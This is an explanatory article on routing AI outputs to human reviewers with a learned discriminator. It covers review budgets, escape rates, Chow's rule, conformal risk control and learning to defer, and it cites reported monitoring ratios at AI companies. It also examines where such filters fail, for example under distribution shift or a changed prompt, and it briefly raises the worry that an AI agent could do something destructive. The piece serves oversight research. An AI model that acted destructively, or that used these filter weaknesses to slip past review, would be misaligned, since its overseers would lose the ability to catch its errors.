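# Using a learned discriminator to choose which AI outputs people review

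## The problem: more AI outputs than people can check

Many organisations now run AI systems that produce more outputs than their staff can read. An output can be an answer to a customer, a medical reading, a change to a program, or the log of what an AI agent did on a company's computers. One response is to train a second model, the *discriminator*, to estimate how likely each output from the first system, the *generator*, is to be wrong or harmful. Human *reviewers* then check the outputs that score worst, and the rest go out unchecked.

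Machine-learning researchers studied parts of this arrangement long before chatbots. Selective prediction is the study of when a model should decline to decide and hand the case over. In learning to defer, researchers also train the system on records of how people do on the same cases, so that it hands a case to a person when the person is likely to do better.

Software companies have the best-documented shortage of reviewers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized firm whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review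 rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The rate at which engineers had to undo changes stayed flat, though He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same shortage across organisations, and its survey found no link between adopting AI review and having less trouble keeping up with reviews.

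The ratio is far more lopsided at the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, according to figures that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collected from the companies' own reports. OpenAI's reporting implies that its system escalates between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review.

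In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) proposes that proper review is possible only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one takes, and C is the reviewer time available. Hiring only delays the shortfall if the load compounds. With load growing 30% a year and capacity otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and his remedy is to limit what people may submit. A discriminator instead lowers V by reducing the number of outputs that a person has to see. If each check takes six minutes, reviewing only the 500 most doubtful of 10,000 outputs takes 50 hours instead of 1,000.

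### From output to release

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, divide the pipeline into five steps: solve, score, select, intervene, and release. The generator produces an output, and the discriminator gives it a numerical score. This score can come from a separate model or from the generator itself. For instance, Gulati and Wunder prompt a model to judge its own answer to a mathematics problem. They compare the probability the model gives to "YES, this is correct" with the estimate of a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

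The third step turns scores into flags, using either a threshold or a *review budget*. With a threshold, the operator picks a level of doubt and holds every output above it for a check. Chow's rule, the classic result in selective prediction, has this form. With a review budget, the operator ranks the outputs and holds the 500 most doubtful, or however many the reviewers can manage. This keeps the workload fixed, but the level of doubt at which an output is held then varies. If the generator suddenly makes twice as many mistakes, a threshold can send the reviewers more work than they have time for. Under a budget, they still check 500 outputs, and most of the extra mistakes may go out.

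A reviewer then accepts, corrects or rejects each flagged output. (Some systems send flagged outputs to a second, more expensive run of the model instead of to a person.) Finally, the operator releases everything the reviewers passed and everything the discriminator did not flag. Companies already run similar filters, including the permission check in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and OpenAI's monitor for its internal agents.

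### Two meanings of "scalable oversight"

AI safety researchers have a name for the wider problem, "scalable oversight", but they use it for two different things.

The older meaning is about quantity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that cleans an office. The designer would like to train it on how happy a user would be after inspecting the room for a few hours, but nobody can inspect every training run for that long. With a limited oversight budget, the designer has to combine a few careful judgments with many quick ones from a learned proxy, such as a check for visible dirt. This is already close to a discriminator with a review budget, though the purpose was to train the robot, not to decide what to release.

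The later meaning is about difficulty. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. They studied it by having non-experts answer hard multiple-choice questions while talking to an unreliable AI assistant. With its help, the non-experts scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone. Each set had only 100 questions, and every participant worked through all of them, so the study did not test what happens when there are too many outputs to check.

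*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both problems: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and complex behaviour is hard to evaluate. Google DeepMind has since switched to the term "amplified oversight" for the second problem. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues (2025) use the term for the task of judging a single output well, and treat finding the cases that need oversight as a separate task.

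Using a discriminator to choose what people review mainly addresses the first problem, volume. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that volume could overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. They also say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. That seems too strong, because work on selective prediction and learning to defer has a lot to offer on which cases to send to a person. The claim is fairer for code and experiments, which are what they have in mind.

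Difficulty matters again, however, when the reviewers are weaker than the system they review. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI rater checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. Replacing the AI's verdict with the human vote on a random sentence would therefore lower accuracy on average. It helps only on groups of sentences where people are more accurate than the AI, such as those on which the AI was least confident in this experiment.

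### A filter in numbers

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 outputs and 300 of them are wrong, so the *base rate* of errors is 3%. Reviewers have time to check 500 outputs, a budget of 5%, so the discriminator flags the 500 it scores as most likely to be wrong. Of those, 180 are wrong and 320 are correct.

*Recall* is the share of all wrong outputs that the discriminator flags, here 180 of 300, or 60%. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, here 180 of 500, or 36%. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with almost two-thirds of the flagged outputs, but errors are still twelve times as common among flagged outputs as among all outputs.

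The reviewers correct 80% of the wrong outputs that reach them, so they fix 144 and miss 36. The other 120 wrong outputs, called *escaped errors*, never reach a reviewer. If the reviewers had picked 500 outputs at random, they would have seen about 15 wrong ones and fixed about 12.

So is this a good filter? The *escape rate*, escaped errors as a share of all wrong outputs, is 120 of 300, or 40%. That sounds poor. The *residual error rate*, escaped errors as a share of all unflagged outputs, is 120 of 9,500, or about 1.3%. That sounds fine. Both describe the same 120 errors, and Gulati and Wunder give the exact link between them:

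residual error rate = base rate × (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − budget share)

With the numbers above, 0.03 × 0.4 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.013. The formula is only a count. The top is the escaped errors as a share of all outputs, and the bottom is the unflagged outputs as a share of all outputs. Once the base rate and the budget are known, either rate can be worked out from the other, so an operator who reports both has not offered two pieces of evidence. The formula also shows why nobody should compare residual error rates between two settings with different base rates. Keep the 500 reviews and change the rest:

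| Filter | Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Wrong outputs among the 500 flagged | Escape rate | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 300 | 180 | 40% | 1.3% |
| Flags at random | 300 | 15 | 95% | 3.0% |
| Flags at random, errors rare | 30 | 1 or 2 | 95% | 0.3% |
| Perfect discriminator, errors common | 3,000 | 500 | 83% | 26% |

The third filter is useless, yet it has the lowest residual error rate in the table. The fourth makes no mistakes, but 500 reviews cannot cover 3,000 errors, so it scores very badly on both measures.

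A customer who receives one answer cares about the residual error rate. Someone worried that an AI agent will occasionally do something destructive cares about the escape rate, since a low residual error rate may only mean that such acts are rare. Sometimes neither rate is enough because, as Naito points out, a more accurate AI can still cause more failures if people use it much more. Suppose the generator improves until only 1.5% of its outputs are wrong, and the volume grows to 50,000. There are then 750 wrong outputs, and with 500 reviews even a perfect discriminator lets 250 through. The escape rate has fallen to 33% and the residual error rate to 0.5%, but the number of escaped errors has doubled.

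None of these figures includes the 36 errors that reviewers saw and missed. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds of loss in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. Their escape rate is the share of wrong answers that no one reviews. Their other measure also counts wrong answers that enter the review queue but are not repaired. In the running example, the escape rate is 40% and the other measure is 52%, because 156 of the 300 errors remain at the end.

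*Calibration* is a separate property. A discriminator is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 20% of the outputs it scores as 20% likely to be wrong are wrong. Calibration doesn't matter under a fixed budget, as Gulati and Wunder note, because only the order of the scores decides which outputs get a flag. If every score were halved, the same 500 outputs would still rank highest. Calibration matters a lot under a threshold, because a rule to flag anything above 10% would flag far fewer outputs after the scores were halved. It also matters for forecasting, because adding up the scores of the unflagged outputs gives an estimate of how many errors escaped, but only if the scores are calibrated. If calibrated scores gave a figure of 120, the halved scores would give 60.

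### The argument in five premises

The argument for letting a discriminator choose what people review depends on five claims. Most of them can be true to varying degrees, and the running example uses assumed values for the first three.

1. **Wrong outputs carry signs that the discriminator can recognise.** Amodei and colleagues gave the worrying case in 2016: a classifier makes a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags it for inspection. If an error looks exactly like a correct output, the discriminator can do no better than chance on it, which with a 5% budget means missing it 19 times in 20.

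2. **The discriminator ranks wrong outputs high enough to fall within the budget.** Recognisable is not the same as reviewed. A wrong output in 501st place escapes just as surely as one in last place, and correct outputs that merely look odd compete for the same 500 places.

3. **Reviewers correct the errors that reach them.** The 80% in the example is an assumption, and *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, recommends treating such a figure as something to measure or else to state openly as an assumption. Recall and correction multiply, so 60% times 80% leaves 48% of all errors fixed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food-assistance payments, varies the two separately. When reviewers look only at what the AI flags, cutting either detection or correction from 80% to 60% leaves 17 jurisdictions able to reach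 their target for errors. When ordinary review continues on the unflagged cases, the figures are 25 with the weaker detection and 24 with the weaker correction. The second does slightly more damage because a case that has had a flag gets no further look.

4. **The first three keep holding as data, models and training change.** Amodei and colleagues warned that safety checks which depend on trained models may fail silently on data unlike what they learned from. Gulati and Wunder found their classifier got worse for all three models they tried when they trained it on one set of mathematics problems and used it on another. Other settings changed along with the problems, so the drop is not purely an effect of new data. They recommend validating the score again after any change to the model, the data or the way the system runs.

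5. **Someone can measure the errors that escape, or at least put a bound on them.** The operator in the example does not know that 300 outputs were wrong. The record shows 500 flags, 144 corrections and 356 outputs that reviewers accepted, and it would look the same whether 120 errors had escaped or 1,200. Naito's reply to the proposal that AI can verify AI starts from the same gap: a verifier that is itself probabilistic has to be verified too, and the corrections alone cannot do that.

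## Selective prediction: handing over the cases a model is unsure of

Any filter of this kind needs a cut-off for how doubtful an output must be before a person should review it. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, gave the standard rule for setting the cut-off in 1970. It depends only on how bad an error is compared with a handover.

### Chow's rule

Count the cost of an error as 1, the cost of a correct answer as 0, and the cost of handing a case to a person as c. Suppose the model's top answer has probability p of being right. If the system releases that answer, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. A handover costs c whatever happens. The handover is therefore cheaper when

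1 − p > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the system should hand over every case in which the top answer is less than 80% likely to be right. Releasing an answer that is 70% likely to be right has an expected cost of 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 cost of a handover. At 90%, the expected cost is only 0.1, so the system should release the answer. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. A $10 review and a $50 error give c = 0.2, while a $10 review and a $1,000 error give c = 0.01, which raises the threshold to 99%.

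As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the rule depends only on whether the probability is above the threshold. With c = 0.2 the threshold is 80%, so probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The cost can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a long contract can have a higher review cost than a one-line reply.

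Chow also showed that handovers have diminishing returns, a result that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates. Suppose the system hands over every case with more than a 20% chance of error, and the operator lowers the threshold slightly. Each extra case has about a 20% chance of being wrong, so it takes about five more handovers to catch one more error. At a 2% threshold, it takes about fifty.

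The derivation uses the true probability that an answer is right, which nobody has. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is no longer appropriate when the confidence scores are only estimates. If a model's "90% sure" answers are right just 70% of the time, an operator with c = 0.2 will release them at an expected loss of 0.3 each. Getting a usable confidence score from a language model is a separate problem. The rule also doesn't account for how well the reviewer would do on the case, which learning to defer does.

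### Coverage and selective risk

Costs are often hard to quantify, such as the cost of an autopilot disengaging needlessly. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), which gives that example, instead describes a system by two rates. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system decides without a person, and *selective risk* is another name for the residual error rate. The filter in the running example has a coverage of 95% and a selective risk of 1.3%.

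*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that sorts peer reviews of scientific papers into three classes: written by a person, written by a person and polished by a language model, or written entirely by AI. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, the classifier decided 79% of reviews automatically with 94.7% accuracy and left the rest for manual review. Out of 1,000 reviews, people would read 210, and about 42 of the other 790 would be labeled incorrectly.

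The accuracy on each class and the mix of classes in the data imply that Sem-Detect would be right about 88% of the time with no threshold. If so, having people read a fifth of the reviews catches about two-thirds of the errors, and about two in five of the reviews they read have a wrong label, which makes the threshold a useful filter. But the 94.7% comes from one test set, with no margin of error, and it depends on the mix of reviews. More than half of the dataset consists of polished reviews, which Sem-Detect classifies well. Before any threshold, it misclassified 35% of the purely human reviews as polished, so a journal whose reviewers mostly write unaided would probably see a different figure.

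Moving the threshold from strict to lax gives a series of such pairs, and plotting them gives the *risk–coverage curve*. It is a good way to compare two confidence scores for the same model. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The simpler score was the largest value in the network's final layer. The more elaborate one measured how much the results varied when the network was run many times with random parts of a layer switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the simpler score and more than 20% with the elaborate one.

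Researchers often reduce the curve to the area beneath it, where lower is better. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), this area estimates how well the system would do if someone picked the coverage at random. In practice, operators choose coverage to fit their review budget. An operator who can review 5% of cases works at 95% coverage, so how well a score does at 20% coverage doesn't matter to them.

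A toy example shows how misleading the area can be. A model gives ten answers, two of them wrong, and reviewers have time to check one. Score A ranks one wrong answer as the most trustworthy and the other as the least. Score B ranks the wrong answers fifth and sixth.

| | Area under the curve | Wrong answers released after one review |
|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.30 | 1 of 9 |
| Score B | 0.15 | 2 of 9 |

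Score B is twice as good as Score A by area, but twice as bad for this operator. Score A does poorly on area because its most trusted answer is wrong, so the selective risk starts at 100% and falls slowly. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises the area for giving too much weight to such confident failures, and proposes counting released errors as a share of all cases instead. That measure seems fairer, but the two scores tie on it at 0.11, so it still doesn't help the operator choose. It is more helpful to report specific points on the curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the risk at 80% and 90% coverage alongside the area, and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules, gives the coverage at a chosen risk.

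### Setting a threshold that holds

Suppose an operator wants a selective risk of at most 1%, so they try many thresholds on some labelled cases and keep the loosest one whose released cases show an error rate below 1%. That error rate tends to understate the true risk, because some thresholds do well on the sample by chance and this method is more likely to select them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm adds a safety margin. The operator supplies a trained model, a confidence score, a target risk, an acceptable probability of failure δ, and *calibration data* (labelled cases the model did not train on). The algorithm then runs as follows.

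1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence.
2. Use the confidence of the middle case as a trial threshold, and count the errors among the cases at or above it.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate at which so few errors would turn up only with some small probability, such as 5%.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a looser threshold. If not, try a stricter one. Each round halves the range that is left to search.
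5. Stop when the range runs out, which takes 13 rounds for 5,000 cases. Every round is another chance to be lucky, so the small probability in step 3 is δ divided by the number of rounds.

The margin comes from step 3. Suppose 500 calibration cases pass a threshold and 3 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 0.6%, but the upper bound at the 5% level is about 1.5%, so this threshold does not meet a 1% target. Even with no errors, it takes 299 cases to bring the bound below 1%, and 29 to bring it below 10%.

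The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the calibration sample, the true error rate among released cases is no higher than the bound the algorithm reports. It applies to all future cases that pass the threshold, taken together, and assumes that the calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from the same source. The bound holds even if the confidence score is poor, but a poor score lowers coverage or leaves the reported bound far above the target.

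Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time. They set the thresholds on about 5,000 images, with δ at 0.001, and tested them on about 5,000 others.

| Target risk | Error rate on test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| 4% | 3.8% | 93.2% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |

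Lowering the target error rate from 5% to 4% reduces coverage by about three points, and going from 2% to 1% reduces it by six, the same pattern of diminishing returns that Chow described. On ImageNet, the method could guarantee a 2% error rate at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

Some targets require many handovers however good the score is. Kotte (2026) gives the minimum in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* If the model is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the target is α, the system must hand over at least (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α) of them. In the running example, with 3% errors and a 1% target, the minimum is about 2%. A perfect discriminator would flag 202 of the 300 wrong outputs, leaving 98 among the 9,798 outputs not handed over. The minimum is much higher for weaker models. On one set of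 factual questions, the models Kotte tested were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a 10% target would require handing over at least 78% of the questions. Across 716 combinations of language model, dataset, score and target, the most powerful of three statistical tests found an acceptable threshold in only 80.

### Which language-model outputs may skip review

The same methods work for language models once someone has decided what counts as a wrong output. One line of work starts from a warning in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) that a guarantee that holds on average can fail for the cases a filter selects. In the paper's drug-discovery dataset, only 3% of the molecules were active against an HIV target. A standard method gave each molecule a set of possible labels that contained the true one 90% of the time, yet about 80% of the molecules it labeled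 only "active" were inactive. The 90% was an average over all molecules, and most of them got the answer "active or inactive", which cannot be wrong. An operator who releases only the outputs that pass a filter therefore needs a guarantee about those outputs.

Jin and Candès therefore control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of mistakes among the selected cases. One use they suggest is medical screening, where a model filters out patients it predicts are low-risk and doctors examine the rest. The method then limits the expected share of high-risk patients among those filtered out.

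Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) use this approach in *Conformal Alignment* to decide which AI outputs can skip expert review. They train a discriminator on part of a labelled set, then use it to score the remaining labelled outputs and all the new ones. For each new output, they count how many of the remaining labelled outputs are bad but score at least as well. If 9 of 500 do, the new output gets a value of (9 + 1) ÷ (500 + 1), or just under 2%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical rule, then finds the largest group of new outputs that can skip review. With 1,000 new outputs and a 5% target for the share of bad outputs in that group, the 400 with the lowest values can skip review if none of those values exceeds 5% × 400 ÷ 1,000 = 2%. If 2% of all outputs are bad but score this well, the 1,000 new outputs include about 20 of them, which is 5% of 400.

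Gui and colleagues guarantee that, on average over repeated draws of labelled and new outputs, at most 5% of the outputs that skip review are bad. The share can be higher in a particular batch. The guarantee requires the labelled and new outputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Independent draws from one source meet this condition.

On trivia questions with a 5% target, about half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat could skip review, but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B could. The method needed only a few hundred labelled answers, whereas taking the model's own estimate of its correctness at face value missed the target. Gui and colleagues also tried the method on chest X-ray reports. They counted a report as acceptable if at least 12 of 14 findings matched those in a radiologist's report, so an acceptable report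 could still miss a collapsed lung.

A guarantee that holds only on average can allow far more coverage than one that holds with high probability. In an extreme case, *Conformal Labeling*, a related method in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025), accepted all of a strong model's outputs on a set of programming problems, while Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm accepted 1%.

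*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a high-probability guarantee. The task is to judge which of two AI answers is better. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. To set a threshold, the method starts with a strict value, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step, stopping before the upper bound on disagreement exceeds the target. Because the order of the tests is fixed and the search stops at the first failure, the method doesn't need to divide δ among the tests.

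Their guarantee ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, the verdicts agree with the majority of human annotators at or above the target rate. It covers only the comparisons that the models decide, and it again assumes independent draws from one source. Because it guarantees agreement with annotators, a verdict that repeats a mistake most of them share counts as a success.

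Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, using 500 labelled comparisons of summaries, a target of 90% agreement and a δ of 10%.

| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, confidence of 0.9 taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold with no safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Trust or Escalate | 55.7% | 90.8% |

At almost the same coverage, success rose from about half of the splits to nine in ten, as δ = 10% should give. Some of the gain may come from using several judges and a better confidence score, but the lack of a margin is enough to explain a success rate near a half. The cases where the models abstained were also harder for people. On a set of chatbot conversations, about 82% of annotators agreed with the majority label when the models abstained, compared with 90% when they decided. In a follow-up,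 *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), using GPT-4's confidence without adjustment never met the target on two of the four datasets.

Most of the 2026 work varies this scheme. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an unsure judge can search the web before the case goes to a person. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that a recent rule for picking the loosest acceptable threshold can miss its target, even when all the data are independent draws from one source. Other researchers train the language model itself to abstain, but according to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), the apparent benefit comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. No threshold works if the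 score is uninformative. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when language models judged prose without a reference answer, all of them were confident but performed close to chance.

### Groups, severe errors and new conditions

All these guarantees apply to averages over the released cases. Suppose that 9,000 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs in the running example are in English and 500 are in Portuguese, and that each group contains 60 of the 120 escaped errors. The selective risk is still 1.3% overall, but it is 0.7% for the English outputs and 12% for the Portuguese outputs.

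An operator can set a separate threshold for each group, but this can lower coverage and requires enough labelled cases from every group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, did this for science exam questions grouped by difficulty, with a target risk of 10%. For the small model Qwen3-4B, coverage fell from 85% with a single threshold to 48% with a guarantee for every group.

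The average also hides how severe the errors are, because each one counts as 1, whether the output misspells a name or deletes a customer's records. An operator can give worse errors more weight, but a bound on the average still doesn't rule out a single disastrous error.

The guarantees also stop holding when new cases differ from the calibration data. Salem and colleagues set a single threshold using equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard ones to half. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials. Defining difficulty by the model's own confidence may have exaggerated the problem, but the figure was still 31% when they used another model's scores. The change in mix doesn't explain all of this, because 11% of trials exceeded the target even without it, against the intended 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute that to the small calibration set. Another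 likely reason is that they tried 100 thresholds and took the loosest that passed, without correcting for the number tried.

Larger changes do more damage. When Kotte moved thresholds to a new dataset where the model's overall error rate was above the target, 14 of 16 moves missed the target. Sem-Detect recognised 91% of AI-written reviews from the models in its training data, but only 67% from other models. But some changes are harmless. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one set of chatbots, tested on answers from others, and still met their target more than 90% of the time.

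Even a new prompt can make a threshold unreliable. Salem and colleagues kept their threshold but asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step before answering. The error rate among released answers rose from 7% to 20%, twice the target. The share of questions handed over also rose, from 13% to 33%, so an operator watching only that share might have thought the filter had become stricter. A new threshold, set on answers to the new prompt, brought the error rate back to 7%, but coverage dropped to 36%.

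## Learning to defer: training on where the human does better

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case handed to a reviewer, however well the reviewer would do on it. That works if reviewers are always right, or are wrong equally often on every kind of case. But a radiologist may diagnose one condition almost perfectly and another less accurately than the model does. The model's uncertainty is then a poor guide to which scans the radiologist should see.

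Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called their approach "learning to defer". One of their examples is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on tumours without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. If the doctor knows some other illness very well, the model should pass on more of those cases than its uncertainty would suggest.

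### The human's errors enter the loss

A training loss is the number that training tries to make small. In the loss for selective prediction, a case costs whatever the model's error costs if the model decides, and a constant if a person does. Madras and colleagues replaced the constant with the person's own loss on that case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote this in terms of right and wrong answers. With a review cost c added, it is

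loss = [model decides] × [model is wrong] + [human decides] × ([human is wrong] + c)

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The *rejector* is the function that chooses who decides.

The ideal rule follows from comparing expected costs. Let e be the chance that the model's best answer is wrong, and h the chance that the human is wrong on a case that looks like this one. Keeping the case costs e, and deferring it costs h + c. The rejector should therefore defer when

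e > h + c

Here are two cases with a review cost of 0.1:

| | Model's chance of error | Human's chance of error | Cost of keeping | Cost of deferring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Keep |
| Case B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Defer |

The system hands over B, the case it is more confident about, and keeps A. No threshold on the model's confidence could do this, because any threshold that hands over B also hands over A. The ideal rule has a total expected loss of 0.45, compared with 0.50 for keeping both cases or deferring both, and 0.55 for deferring only A.

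If h is the same for every case, the rule reduces to comparing e with a constant, which is Chow's rule. Madras and colleagues proved that the older loss is this special case of their own loss. So learning to defer can beat selective prediction only if people's error rates vary from case to case and the rejector can predict how. Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray experiments with a simulated radiologist show this. Estimating the radiologist's accuracy improved on using the model's confidence alone when the radiologist did better on scans that showed a support device, but not when the radiologist was 70% accurate on all scans.

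People may also have information the model lacks, such as a patient's history. The rejector doesn't receive that information either, so it has to predict from the scan alone when the history is likely to help.

Madras and colleagues also considered fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group. Combining a model with a person can also create unfairness that neither has alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on about 25,000 tweets, using a classifier for hate speech and offensive language and a simulated moderator. The classifier's false-alarm rate was 23 percentage points higher on tweets in African-American English than on other tweets, and the moderator's was 3 points higher. When the more confident of the two decided each case, the combined system's gap was 45 points. With Mozannar and Sontag's own method, the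 gap was 29 points, still larger than the classifier's alone.

### A loss that a network can learn from

The loss above counts errors, so a neural network can't learn from it directly. Training makes tiny changes to the network's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. But a tiny change usually changes none of the network's decisions, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which direction is better. Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that should be lowest where the true loss is lowest.

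A poor surrogate can fail completely. Madras and colleagues used one that weights the model's loss and the human's loss by the probability of deferring. When Mozannar and Sontag adapted it to sorting photographs into ten classes, the system almost never deferred except to the best simulated experts. The classifier had fitted its training images so well that its loss on them fell to zero while the expert's loss did not change, so the classifier appeared better than the expert on those images. Anyone who trains a discriminator can run into the same problem, because a model's results on its own training data are a poor guide to where it will fail. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training the classifier and the rejector on different data.

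Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more answer. For a task with ten labels, the network has eleven outputs, and a standard formula turns the eleven scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss on one training case is

L = −log p(true label) − [human was right] × log p(defer)

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. It is zero when the true label has the whole share and grows without limit as that share approaches zero. The second term appears only when the human got the case right, and it rewards the network for moving some of the share to "defer". When the human was wrong, any share on "defer" only takes away from the true label, so training reduces the "defer" share. After training, the system defers whenever "defer" has the largest share.

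An example shows why this leads to the right rule. Suppose that in a large group of cases that look alike to the network, one label is correct for 80% and the human is right on 95%. The average loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to these frequencies: 0.80 for that label, 0.20 for all the other labels together, and 0.95 for "defer". These add up to 1.95, so the label gets 41%, "defer" gets 49%, and the system defers. In general, "defer" gets the largest share exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the most likely label is, which is the ideal rule when there is no review cost.

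Mozannar and Sontag used the CIFAR-10 photographs in their main experiment. They deliberately weakened the network, which was right 90.5% of the time by itself. The simulated expert knew some of the classes perfectly and guessed at random on the rest.

| Classes the expert knows | Expert alone | System with Mozannar and Sontag's loss | System comparing separate confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
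| 2 | 28% | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 | 55% | 93.4% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 82% | 97.3% | 97.35% |

An expert who was right only 55% of the time still raised accuracy by about three points, because all of the expert's mistakes were in classes that the system could learn to handle itself rather than defer to the expert.

The last column comes from a simpler method. One network learns the labels, and another learns to predict whether the expert will be right. The expert decides a case when the second network's confidence in the expert is higher than the first network's confidence in its own label. Mozannar and Sontag's loss beat this method by about half a point on average over the ten experts they tried. A variant that halves the weight of the true label on cases the expert gets right, so that training focuses more on the other cases, gained about one point but lacks the original's theoretical guarantee.

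With only 2,000 training images the gap was much wider, 70% against 62%. However, Mozannar and Sontag's system deferred 64% of the images and the other deferred 27%, with no penalty for deferring in either case. An operator who can review 5% of outputs can't conclude much from this comparison. The X-ray experiments are a fairer test, because Mozannar and Sontag compared the methods at equal shares of deferred cases. They ranked cases by how far the "defer" score exceeded the best label's score and deferred the highest-ranked first. With a radiologist who was always right on scans showing a support device and right on 70% of the others, their method did better at every share.

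### What the guarantees promise

Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate loss is *Bayes consistent*, meaning that minimising it produces the ideal rule, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule. Without this property, more data can lead a system more reliably to the wrong rule. The guarantee does not cover real models, which can represent only some rules.

A surrogate is *realizable consistent* if minimising it finds a classifier and rejector that make no errors together with the human, whenever such a pair exists among the models the operator could train.

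Mozannar and Sontag's loss does not have this property, and a single case shows why. The human is right, and the network puts 90% on "defer" and 5% on the true label. The system defers and gets the answer right. Yet the loss is 3.1 (with natural logarithms), nearly all of it from the first term, which penalises the classifier for an answer that nobody will use. A classifier of limited capacity then spends part of that capacity on cases it will hand over anyway. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, put both terms inside one logarithm:

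L = −2 log( p(true label) + [human was right] × p(defer) )

The loss for the same case is now 0.10. When the human is right, the network can either predict the correct label or defer, with no penalty for choosing one over the other.

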